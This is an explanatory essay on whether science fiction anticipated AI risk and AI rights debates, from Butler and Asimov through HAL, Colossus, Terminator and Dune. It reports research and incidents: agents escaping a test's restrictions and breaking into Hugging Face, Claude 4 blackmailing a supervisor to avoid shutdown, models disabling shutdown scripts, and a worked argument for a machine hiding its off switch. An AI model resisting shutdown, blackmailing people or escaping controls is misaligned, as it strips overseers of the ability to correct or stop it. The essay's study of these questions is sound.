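# Science fiction as a source of foresight about AI risks and AI rights

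## What would it take for a story to have anticipated a debate about AI?

Writers imagined thinking machines long before engineers tried to build any. Accounts of artificial intelligence (AI) usually begin with the first electronic computers of the 1940s, according to EBSCO's reference article *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence*, and until then the subject belonged mostly to philosophy and fiction. Two plots recur in the fiction, one about machines that turn on their makers and one about people who own machines that want their freedom. Many works use both. In the Czech writer Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the origin of the word "robot", artificial factory workers rise up and replace humanity. *Robota* means something like "slave" in Czech, according to World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (2023), which makes it hard not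 to sympathise with the rebels. Later examples include Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965), the animated film collection *The Animatrix* (2003), the television series *Caprica* (2010) and the film *Ex Machina* (2015).

Commentators in 2026 often describe such works as forecasts that have come true. In February, Shonar Lala's *‘I’m afraid, Dave’* (2026) called HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, "prophetic". In July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their restrictions during a test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning tools. The journalist Bhavdeep Kang then made a broader claim in The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper: "Science fiction has a disconcerting tendency to become reality." She credited Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer,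 with foreseeing the danger in 1951, and the novelists Arthur C. Clarke, Frank Herbert and Isaac Asimov with predicting it in the 1960s.

On those dates, the scientist came first by about a decade, but the dates need correcting. Asimov's robot story "Runaround" appeared in 1942, as Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026) recounts, so at least one of the novelists was at work well before Turing spoke. Turing also knew an older novel on the subject, Samuel Butler's satire *Erewhon* (1872), which he mentioned with approval, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic*. Whether fiction or science came first depends on how far back one looks and how loosely one describes what was foreseen.

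The claim needs a stricter form before anyone can test it. From here on, a story counts as anticipating a problem if it described both the problem and its cause before people outside fiction were discussing that problem. People usually rely instead on hindsight matching, which means searching old stories for resemblances after the outcome is known. There are so many stories that this search rarely fails to find a match.

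### The two debates

The first debate is about control. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. A misaligned system with little power can do little harm. People most fear an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of society against the will of humans, by force or by other means.

The argument connecting the two developed over about forty years. Turing thought machines more intelligent than people were a remote prospect, though "not astronomically remote", and said that eventually "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed how this might happen quickly. A machine able to design better machines would start a chain reaction in which each generation built a more capable successor. He called this an intelligence explosion, which *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025)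 compares to a rocket that launches another rocket. In 1993 the academic and novelist Vernor Vinge added two steps, which Kang summarises. Governments would race to build such machines even if they understood the danger, and confinement would eventually fail because a mind that thinks much faster than its keepers would find a way out. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two colleagues warned in the press that success in creating AI might be the last big event in human history.

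Much of the argument in 2026 is about whether anyone can act on these warnings. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that researchers are working on kill switches and other safeguards, while investors press AI companies to build quickly and competitors release powerful models, some of them free. Experts also disagree about the size of the danger. The Standard's *Address concerns over potential AI threats*, a Kenyan editorial, cites Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. It also cites Sandra Wachter of Oxford, who is suspicious of warnings that resemble a film and says "Terminator scenarios" distract from the harm AI is already doing.

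The second debate is about whether people could owe anything to an AI. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Torturing a dog wrongs the dog itself, whereas smashing a car wrongs only the car's owner. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Companies have it, so it doesn't require a mind. An AI could in principle have either moral status or legal personhood without the other. Philosophers and lawyers took up both questions well before today's chatbots existed. Hilary Putnam wrote about the civil rights of robots in 1964, and Lawrence Solum examined legal personhood for AI in 1992.

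Moral status depends heavily on consciousness. National Geographic reports that experts overwhelmingly agree today's generative AI is not sentient, though one expert it quotes adds that nobody understands how self-awareness arises even in people. This uncertainty leaves the question open for future systems.

The debates about AI risks and AI rights conflict over shutting machines down. The power to do so is the most basic safeguard for controlling AI, but if the machine is conscious, using it may be a grave wrong. The essay in World Literature Today makes this point about the destruction of thinking machines in *Dune*, which readers find easy to applaud. HAL is relevant to both debates because he kills most of a crew and then pleads with the survivor not to disconnect him. Anyone who claims that a film "predicted" 2026 therefore has to specify which debate they mean.

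### Predicting, warning and exploring

Judging novels as forecasts conflicts with how the American novelist Ursula K. Le Guin described science fiction. In *Introduction to The Left Hand of Darkness* (1976), she wrote, "Science fiction is not predictive; it is descriptive." She considered prediction the work of prophets, clairvoyants and futurologists.

Le Guin treated science fiction as a thought-experiment whose purpose is to describe the present world. Her example was Mary Shelley, who supposes that a young doctor creates a human being in his laboratory and then sees what happens. Le Guin meant the androgynous people of her own novel as an observation about what people, at odd moments, already are, not as a forecast about human biology. She was arguing against the common idea that science fiction extrapolates by taking a present trend, intensifying it and extending it into the future.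 She compared that method to feeding mice huge doses of a food additive to learn what small doses do to people over many years. The mice nearly always get cancer, and she thought strictly extrapolative fiction nearly always ends in lost liberty or extinction. She did allow that artists and scientists can sometimes be seers, perhaps once in a lifetime.

This undercuts much of the enthusiasm in newspapers, but it does not settle whether fiction can anticipate a debate. A writer who honestly works out what would follow if people owned a thinking servant may describe a real problem without predicting when it will arise or believing that the servant will ever exist.

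A reader should ask whether a writer meant to predict, to warn or to explore. A prediction fails if events turn out otherwise. A warning is harder to judge, because its author hopes that people will prevent what it describes, and a warning that works looks afterwards like a false alarm. An exploration works out the consequences of a premise without predicting events, so the fair criticism is that the consequences don't follow. Writers often mix these purposes. In 1863 Butler sent a New Zealand newspaper a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, under the name Cellarius. He declared that machine supremacy was only a matter of time and called for "war to the death" against every machine. But the letter was also a mock-solemn exercise in applying Darwin to steam engines, and quoting the prediction without the joke makes Butler sound more like a forecaster than he was.

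### The five checks

A story must pass five checks to count as anticipating a debate rather than just resembling it. The first is whether it was published before the first non-fiction statement of the same problem. Vinge's 1992 novel about a superintelligence that humans wake by accident came twenty-seven years after Good's intelligence explosion, so it cannot have anticipated that idea. The result of this check depends heavily on how the problem is worded. The idea that machines might one day rule was in print by 1863, but the first date for the narrower idea that a self-improving machine might surpass its makers has to be searched for separately.

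The next criterion is mechanism, meaning whether the writer gave the cause or only the outcome. The robot in "Runaround" circles a pool uselessly because two of its rules conflict. Its builders had strengthened the rule about self-preservation to protect an expensive machine. An engineer could learn something from that. By contrast, Gulf News' *Ever-smarter AI ‘breaks out’ in test* summarises the premise of *The Terminator* (1984) as an AI becoming self-aware and deciding that humans are the problem. The summary gives no reason for the AI's decision, so it lacks a mechanism.

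A story also has to be specific enough that it could have failed to fit. Le Guin's remark about mice and cancer applies here, because a story in which technology ends badly will match almost any bad news. Lala wonders whether HAL's false report of a fault was a "hallucination", the term now used for confident falsehoods from large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. But in her account HAL invents the fault to harm the crew, while a language model can hallucinate without any such purpose, so the two cases share only the false statement. Yu (2026) gives a better example in *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, which compares well-known stories with how engineers actually built AI. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a computer learns what is funny from jokes that two people have graded for it, and when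 they disagree it tends to side with the newer grader. Companies now train language models partly on human ratings. Heinlein could easily have had a programmer type in the rules of humour instead, and the story would not have matched this method.

A story is better evidence of foresight if it neither borrowed from the debate nor started it. Herbert named the ancient crusade against computers in *Dune* the Butlerian Jihad, an allusion to Samuel Butler according to Sci Phi Journal, so the two writers do not count as independent sources of the same warning. A story can also influence what it appears to predict. Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* (1992) is the source of the "metaverse", the immersive virtual world on which Mark Zuckerberg later spent billions of dollars. Stephenson deserves credit for the idea, but the likeness between his novel and Zuckerberg's project is poor evidence of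 foresight because the project drew on the novel.

The last check is what else the work got wrong. Butler thought that watches might drive clocks to extinction. He also expected the ruling machines to be free of jealousy and greed and to keep people kindly, much as people keep horses and dogs, which is far from what alarms researchers now. Admirers seldom quote those passages. Yu is unusual in recording what stories failed to anticipate. The top-ranked work in his list, Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), scores zero for machines that make research discoveries, and he found no story from before 2017 that clearly describes the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. His method still relies on hindsight, since he chose which features to look for after he knew the outcome, but the zeros give readers some idea of how much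 the matches leave out.

The five results cannot be combined into a single score. If a story came late or clearly borrowed its idea, its writer was not first, however vivid the story. An early story that does not explain what causes the events it depicts may have come first and still have been of no practical use to anyone. A writer's wrong guesses help show whether a correct one was luck, since one correct guess proves less when the writer made many.

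Kang's claim does poorly under this treatment. She presents the novelists as having predicted the dangers of "self-aware, self-replicating AIs", but her account of the July incident involves neither self-awareness nor replication. She describes agents that worked together, evaded controls and attacked another company's database. The closest match in her article is the argument that confinement will fail, which Vinge made outside fiction, in 1993.

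We also cannot say how well a story fits an event until we settle what happened, and people disagree about this incident. The Free Press Journal quotes OpenAI's description of it as a "warning shot", with agents able to "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Eoin Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argued three months later that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, which were following a logical path to an outside server, and that commentators had uncritically accepted the industry's version. Even on his account, the agents got somewhere their makers did not expect, which is a modest kind of misalignment, but the incident is much less like a film.

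### Stories and landmarks by date

The table lists the main works alongside the non-fiction landmarks. Butler's letter is listed as fiction because it is satire in an invented voice, though a newspaper printed it among its correspondence. The four works at the centre of the inquiry all came too late to be the first to raise the general worry. Turing had raised the loss of control fourteen years before *Dune*, and Putnam had raised the rights of robots almost forty years before *The Animatrix*. *Caprica* and *Ex Machina* came later still. Any claim that one of the four anticipated the debate therefore has to rest on some narrower cause or consequence that the earlier writers had missed.

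| Year | Fiction | Non-fiction |
|---|---|---|
| 1863 | Butler, *Darwin Among the Machines* | |
| 1872 | Butler, *Erewhon* | |
| 1920 | Čapek, *R.U.R.* | |
| 1942 | Asimov, "Runaround" | |
| 1951 | | Turing, BBC broadcasts |
| 1964 | | Putnam on the civil rights of robots |
| 1965 | Herbert, *Dune* | Good on the intelligence explosion |
| 1966 | Heinlein, *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* | |
| 1968 | Kubrick and Clarke, *2001: A Space Odyssey* | |
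| 1984 | *The Terminator* | |
| 1992 | Vinge, *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Solum on legal personhood for AI |
| 1993 | | Vinge on the technological singularity |
| 2003 | *The Animatrix* | |
| 2010 | *Caprica*; Chiang, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* | |
| 2014 | | Hawking, Russell and colleagues, press warning |
| 2015 | *Ex Machina* | |

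## Which older stories of machine revolt gave a cause that researchers later recognised?

Few stories of machine revolt explain the revolt well enough for an engineer to learn from them. Most of those that do give one of four causes: the machine's instructions conflict, it carries out an instruction too thoroughly, a government gives it control of weapons, or it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Researchers have made their own arguments about each cause, sometimes decades after the story and sometimes before it.

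### Rules that conflict and rules that work too well

Asimov's robots obey three laws in order of priority. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they break the first law. The third requires it to protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. The robot in "Runaround" circles its pool because it approaches to carry out an order to fetch selenium, then retreats under the strengthened third law. Another of the robot stories, "Liar!", shows a gap in the laws. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, describes a robot that must hurt someone whether it tells the truth or withholds it, and the first law gives it no way to choose.

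Some researchers came to share Asimov's doubts about fixed rules. In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen found serious flaws both in giving machines ethical rules and in letting them learn ethics, and recommended combining the two. But many AI ethicists were influenced by Asimov, according to Nautilus, so their agreement with him is weak evidence of his foresight.

In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), Asimov moved from one confused robot to a set of Machines that manage the world economy. The Machines make small errors that reduce their opponents' influence. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that they have extended the first law from individual people to humanity as a whole, and that they protect themselves first because humanity would suffer if anyone destroyed them. There is no revolt, and Calvin thinks the arrangement may be for the best. Asimov later stated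 the extension as a "zeroth law", which forbids a robot to harm humanity and outranks the other three. Nautilus calls it "a doomsday clause", because a robot could use it to justify atrocities against some people for the good of the rest.

In Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947), machines follow a single directive, "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They apply it so thoroughly that they interfere in every part of life and lobotomise people who resist. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes a timeline of early arguments about AI as a catastrophic risk, and lists this story as the first entry for the idea that human values are too complicated to fit into a short rule.

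Thirteen years after Williamson, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) applied the same reasoning to real machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener argued that because machines act faster than people can follow, their owners need to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what they actually want. As an example of machines outperforming their makers, he cited existing programs that learned to play draughts and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play.

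Wiener credited stories written long before computers with recognising the danger of literal obedience. He cited old tales of magic such as "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a boy orders a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. He also cited W. W. Jacobs' "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener argued that machinery could cause the same problem because an automatic process might finish before its owner had enough information to interfere.

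### Giving a machine control of the weapons

Wiener's most alarming example was nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Engineers would have to train such a machine on war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars for it to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the nation to secure "a nominal victory on points".

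The British novelist Dennis Feltham Jones wrote the best-known story on this theme six years later. In *Colossus* (1966), which became a film in 1970, the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles and then discovers that the Soviet Union has built one too. The two computers join forces and threaten to fire the missiles unless both governments obey. Colossus's makers wanted it to prevent war, and it does so without malfunctioning, by ruling the world. Wiener had worried about this kind of gap between a stated purpose and a real one.

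Jones' plot also depends on competition between states. Muehlhauser pairs the novel with a non-fiction argument about the same pressure by a writer named Cade. Cade supposed that a government had built a machine cleverer than its ministers. If the government restricted the machine's information, the machine would give worse advice. If it did not, it would in effect surrender the country to the machine. But a country that accepted the second option would soon dominate the rest, so the others would have to follow or submit. Cade's argument explains why sensible people might knowingly give up control, and it does not require a villain. He and Jones published in the same year, so neither has a clear claim to have been first.

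### Why a machine might resist being switched off

One response to the danger in these stories is to turn the machine off, which Turing considered in 1951. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes him on keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", though Turing thought our species would still feel greatly humbled. But in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a BBC radio talk from the same year, he expected machines to take control because he thought they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Turing doesn't explain in either passage why a machine would object to being turned off.

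In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL learns that two astronauts are discussing whether to disconnect him, concludes that this would endanger the mission and turns on the crew. Clarke's novel, published the same year, adds an earlier cause. Mission planners had ordered HAL to hide the purpose of the voyage from the astronauts, although he was designed to give people accurate information, and he began to make mistakes under the strain of doing both. Like Asimov, Clarke started with conflicting instructions, and his machine then defends itself because it has a job to finish.

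Good explained in 1970 how a machine might prevent people from switching it off. As Muehlhauser quotes him, the machine could recommend its own operators and suggest paying them well. It could choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its critics ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned. Good concluded that people should watch a machine's motivation as they should a politician's. These steps are more plausible than HAL's murders because each would look like ordinary administration, but Good still took for granted that the machine would want to stay on.

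The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro tried to derive a machine's desire to stay switched on from very few assumptions. Suppose, for example, that someone sends a machine to collect a prescription before the pharmacy closes, and it picks the plan most likely to succeed. It has no fear of being off, and its makers never told it to protect itself. But it cannot collect the prescription while it is off, so any plan in which its owner switches it off halfway scores worse than the same plan without the interruption.

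Suppose the machine has a 90 per cent chance of bringing the medicine home if it stays on and no chance if it doesn't. If it leaves its off switch alone, there is a 30 per cent chance that the owner will press it, so the overall chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 per cent. If it hides the switch first, the chance of a press falls to 10 per cent and the chance of success rises to 81 per cent, so the machine hides the switch. It would do the same if the errand were to post a parcel.

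Staying switched on is therefore an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues because it helps with almost any other goal. Gathering resources is another. Money and fuel help with most errands, so the machine has a reason to gather more than anyone meant it to have. A third is resisting reprogramming. If the owner reprograms the machine to water the garden, the medicine will not arrive, so judged by its present goal, it should resist the change.

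Omohundro (2008) used a chess-playing robot as his example because it sounds harmless. He argued that, without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In a talk that March, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he compared it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He based the argument on economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste fuel driving in circles. He thought a machine able to inspect and improve itself would remove such inconsistent preferences and other flaws until it behaved like the rational agent of economic theory, which always chooses the action with the best expected result. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled red-faced audience members standing up and shouting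 "economics doesn't describe intelligence".

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program searches only among chess moves. Its goal has no meaning outside the game, so it will never consider trying to stop someone from unplugging it, however much computing power it gets. This is true of chess programs, but it is much less reassuring about a system that can read its owner's email and run commands on a computer, because such a system may be able to interfere with its off switch.

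Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts that staying on would help a machine achieve many goals but denies that this settles what it will do. A machine may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and self-preservation could serve one while damaging another. Destroying humanity would also badly set back most goals, so to argue that a machine that hides a switch would also cause a catastrophe, one needs further premises about what it values and how much. Thorstad also examines a 2024 proof by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under Thornley's conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to bring it about. One condition is that the agent attaches no importance to the tampering itself. In the errand example, hiding the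 switch gains 18 percentage points, so a machine that gave tampering a larger penalty than that would leave the switch alone. Designers could try to build in such a penalty, although Thorstad warns that known methods for making machines accept shutdown also make them perform worse.

The novelist Thomas J. Ryan used much of Omohundro's argument thirty-one years earlier. In *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a program spreads by breaking into computer systems and finds ways to improve its own intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, it then comes to seek self-preservation and more resources as means to other ends, and fakes its own death to grow in secret. Muehlhauser describes the plot in terms that philosophers coined decades later, which makes the match look closer than it would have in 1977. Still, Ryan's program began with a much narrower purpose and came to seek survival and resources, two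 of the things Omohundro expected almost any capable machine to seek.

### The dispute over *The Terminator*

Skynet, the military computer network in the *Terminator* films, is much more famous than P1 but much less popular with researchers. Characters in the films explain why it attacks, which the newspaper summary omits when it says that Skynet simply decides humans are the problem. In the first film (1984), a soldier from the future says that Skynet "saw all people as a threat". *Terminator 2* (1991) adds the attempt to switch it off. The military removes human decisions from strategic defence, Skynet learns rapidly and becomes self-aware, and it "fights back" when its operators panic and "try to pull the plug".

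Many people who work on AI risk wish journalists would stop mentioning *The Terminator*. The journalist Kelsey Piper complained in 2021 that stories about robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on the subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, said in 2018 that everyone on all sides was annoyed by articles with a picture of the Terminator on top. Eden (2016) explains in *The Singularity Controversy* that careful accounts of the danger concern machines that are indifferent to people, and he considers the sudden appearance of hostile ones "anthropomorphic, irrational, and hence highly implausible". He thought *2001* and *Ex Machina* were subtler. AISafety.info also criticises the film's androids, saying that killer robots in human form are unlikely because the design is so inefficient.

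In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous writer skluug replied that the critics had misremembered the films. Skynet never expresses hatred. It attacks because people threaten it, which skluug considers a case of instrumental goals. The critics may be thinking of *The Matrix*, where a machine compares humanity to a plague in a speech. AISafety.info adds in the films' favour that competition makes the rise of Skynet hard to avoid, and that its resistance to being disabled fits the argument that staying on helps with almost any goal. Skluug concedes that the time travel is absurd and that the war is too evenly matched. A machine far cleverer than people would presumably find a better method than shooting at them.

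Skluug is right about the malice, at least on the dialogue quoted. The claim about instrumental goals is weaker, because self-preservation is instrumental only if the machine wants to survive for some further purpose, and neither explanation includes one for Skynet. *Terminator 2* puts the fight immediately after the moment of self-awareness, so a viewer could just as easily conclude that anything conscious wants to live. Omohundro's argument about a chess robot doesn't require the robot to be conscious. HAL illustrates that argument better because the mission gives HAL a reason to stay on.

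### What happened when researchers tested AI models

Once language models could act on their own, researchers began to test whether they would behave like this. In 2025 Lynch and colleagues gave Anthropic's model Claude 4 access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor intended to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. As Thorstad recounts, it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Lynch and colleagues tested 16 major models in crises of this kind. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that several of them tried blackmail when they had no other way to achieve their assigned goal.

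The resemblance to HAL is close, since in both cases a machine discovers a private plan to disconnect it and acts against the planners. But the researchers chose the situation, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments, objects that under their design a model could keep pursuing its goal only by causing harm. The models may have been solving the problem they were given rather than trying to survive, and some reasoned about what was good for the organisation. The review rates the evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive.

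This objection is weaker against Omohundro than it first appears, because he said that machines would treat shutdown as an obstacle to their task, which is a kind of problem-solving, and not that they would love life. The harder problem, which the review also raises, is that a test with a lurid scenario cannot distinguish that reasoning from a simpler habit the scenario happens to trigger, perhaps one the models picked up from stories.

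Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Thorstad does not find this surprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that shutdown was anything but an interruption. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent only when they told it to put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

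Other accounts give different figures for these experiments. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that Grok 4 still interfered about 90 per cent of the time under the strongest instruction, and *Existential Indifference* (2026) cites resistance of up to 97 per cent when models were explicitly told not to interfere. The exact rate for Grok 4 is therefore uncertain, but the accounts agree that some models interfered with a shutdown script without being asked and that others rarely did. In an earlier round, o3 disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to comply and in 7 of 100 with one, while Claude and Gemini models almost always followed the procedure.

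Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer a looming catastrophe. The test involved no serious harm, it was a single study of a single task, most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models, and clearer instructions could remove the behaviour. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind demonstrated the last point in 2025. Three leading models stopped resisting when the researchers explained that they could comply by requesting the next problem as usual. The models also stopped resisting when told that the shutdown was happening because a more capable system would replace them. This second result counts against comparing the models to HAL, since a machine determined to survive should have resisted harder when told it would be replaced.

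Migliarini and colleagues have since tried to find a bias towards survival without staging a crisis. *Existential Indifference* describes a test in which a model must judge whether a company should replace one AI system with an upgrade. The model is sometimes cast as the current system and sometimes as its proposed replacement. If it invents switching costs in the first role and dismisses the same costs in the second, the researchers count that as bias. The model no longer has to choose between blackmail and shutdown, but the test measures only its arguments, not its actions.

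### Applying the five checks

The first two checks, date and mechanism, are the easiest to set out side by side.

| Story | Cause of the trouble | Non-fiction counterpart | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Runaround" (1942) | Rules that conflict | Wallach and Allen (2009) | Fiction |
| "With Folded Hands" (1947) | A rule that machines apply too thoroughly | Wiener (1960) | Fiction |
| "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | Machines that protect themselves in order to protect humanity | Omohundro (2008) | Fiction |
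| *Colossus* (1966) | Rival states that give up control for advantage | Wiener (1960) on weapons; Cade (1966) on rivalry | Non-fiction on weapons; a tie on rivalry |
| *2001* (1968) | A mission that shutdown would endanger | Omohundro (2008) | Fiction |
| *The Adolescence of P1* (1977) | Survival and resources as means to an end | Omohundro (2008) | Fiction |
| *Terminator 2* (1991) | Resistance to shutdown, for no stated purpose | Good (1970) | Non-fiction |

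Fiction described machines that protect themselves before Omohundro did, but comparing dates alone slightly overstates how much it anticipated him. He argued that nearly any goal would lead to this behaviour, and none of the novelists claimed that. Asimov's Machines protect themselves because of one particular law, and HAL because of one particular mission.

"With Folded Hands" and "The Evitable Conflict" give the most specific causes. In both, a rule that sounds kind causes humans to lose control, and a story about angry machines could not have fitted Wiener's argument in the same way. *Terminator 2* gives the least specific cause, because almost any threatened creature fights back.

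It is harder to establish that the writers and the scientists reached their ideas independently, because they read each other. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965, drafted in 1963 and amended in 1964) named the intelligence explosion. People often quote its claim that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention we need ever make, but some, including Gizmodo, leave out Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good found it curious that so few people made this point outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." He mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one. His remarks are good evidence that fiction was ahead on the question of control, because he was a scientist working on the subject at the time and had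 no later outcome to match the stories to.

HAL is weaker evidence of independent foresight because I. J. Good advised Kubrick on supercomputers for *2001*, according to You On AI's *I. J. Good*. Good was one of the few scientists who had already written about keeping such machines under control. Williamson has a better claim to independence from computer science, since he published before Turing's broadcasts, but he was working in the tradition of literal-minded genies that Wiener later cited.

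The stories also made large errors. Clarke and Kubrick put a thinking computer on a crewed voyage to Jupiter in the year 2001. Jones expected governments to build the most powerful machines, but private companies built all the models in these experiments. Asimov's engineers can install a law in a robot and rely on it to take effect, even if not in the way they wanted. Today's developers have much less direct control. They train a model on text, adjust it with human or AI feedback and then test what it does. Cameron Berg, who directs an AI research institute, told Nautilus that developers cannot simply instruct a model to be "pro-social" and consider the problem solved.

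## Did Dune anticipate the arguments about dependence on AI and about banning it?

Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) is set about ten thousand years after a war against computers, the Butlerian Jihad, which Herbert explains in a few scattered lines. An old woman from the Bene Gesserit, an order that trains its members' minds and bodies, tells the young hero how the war began. People handed their thinking over to machines because they hoped this would free them, but it "only permitted other men with machines to enslave them". The machines themselves never revolt. According to Herbert's glossary, the Jihad lasted 93 years and left behind a religious commandment: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

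Herbert blamed both the people who stopped thinking for themselves and the people with machines who then took advantage of them. The glossary includes "conscious robots" among the things the crusaders destroyed, but Herbert doesn't mention anything the robots did to deserve it.

*Dune notes*, a collection of quotations and comments on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, draws on Herbert's later novels to argue that the Jihad was never a war of survival. In one novel, a preacher tells the crusaders that humans "must set their own guidelines", which would be an odd complaint if the machines were killing people. Alia, who has inherited her ancestors' memories of the period, wishes she had a compliant machine to advise her in place of a man she distrusts. She would hardly want one if her ancestors remembered machines trying to exterminate them. A character in *God Emperor of Dune* (1981) does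 have a vision of machines hunting the last humans, but Herbert put them in a possible future and did not make them the cause of the Jihad.

Herbert was blunter outside fiction. In *Without Me You're Nothing* (1980), a book about home computers, he dismissed the idea that computer intelligence would one day defeat human intelligence as a scare story that made good drama, "but it ain't gonna happen". He worried more about how people use their tools and about the power structures that grow up around them. The Free Press Journal describes the underlying theme of *Dune* as the existential threat from thinking machines, which is close to the story Herbert rejected.

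### A different war in the prequels

Many people who cite *Dune* are describing *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* (2002), a prequel that Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson published sixteen years after his death. In its opening, which the bookseller Powell's reproduces, people let efficient machines do their everyday tasks and gradually stop thinking, much as in Herbert's account. Twenty ambitious humans calling themselves Titans then conquer the empire by giving its servile machines the ambition to conquer. A century later, one Titan, wanting more time for his pleasures, gives his AI network too much access. The network seizes his planet, spreads to the others, names itself Omnius and rules for a thousand years.

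The prequel therefore keeps Frank Herbert's cause and adds an AI takeover. The takeover follows from a careless decision about access, which makes it a more useful warning than a machine that simply turns evil. But the prequel came 37 years after *Dune* and long after Good and Vinge had written about machines escaping control, so Frank Herbert deserves neither credit nor blame for the takeover.

Journalists often combine the two versions. Indulgexpress' *Did Dune Author Frank Herbert predict the AI boom* quotes Herbert's line about "other men with machines", then describes a rebellion against machines that "had taken over humanity". MeinMMO's *Vor 163 Jahren sagte ein Schafzüchter die Gefahren durch KI voraus* (2026), from a German games site, presents the prequels' human slaves and their privileged overseers as background to the 1965 novel. *What was the War of the Thinking Machines in 'Dune: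 Prophecy'?*, an explainer about the television series, traces the war's name to Manion Butler, a politician in the prequels.

A third cause comes from *The Dune Encyclopedia* (1984), a companion volume by other writers, in which the war starts after a machine aborts a woman's healthy foetus. The Blaze's *What 'Dune' teaches us about human achievement and the dangers of AI* treats that as the cause in *Dune* itself. SlashFilm's *What Happened To The Thinking Machines In The Dune Universe*, however, separates Herbert's account from the later books, and Popular Science's *'Dune' tried to warn us against AI* gives his version correctly.

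The two wars suggest different remedies. If Omnius is the danger, people need machines that stay under control. Perfectly obedient machines would not reduce the danger Herbert described and might make it worse, since the "other men" would be giving the orders.

### Butler's argument for destroying the machines

Samuel Butler was a sheep farmer in New Zealand when he published his 1863 letter, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Butler traced machines back to simple ancestors such as the lever, the wedge and the pulley, as a naturalist might trace animals. He thought people were breeding their own successors by giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves every year. He expected self-regulation to eventually do for machines what intellect had done for humans. More and more people, he wrote, spent their lives tending machines. Butler argued that if it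 was no longer possible to destroy the machines, as some might object, this proved that human servitude had already begun.

Butler recalled in a later preface that this letter was the first part of *Erewhon* (1872) that he wrote. In the novel, which Turing later cited, the narrator visits a country that has destroyed its machinery and reads the treatise that persuaded it to do so. The treatise's author argues that machines could become conscious even though they have little consciousness now, because molluscs have little too and machines are developing far faster than animals did. He adds that machines can have a reproductive system even though they need people to breed, just as red clover has one even though it needs bees.

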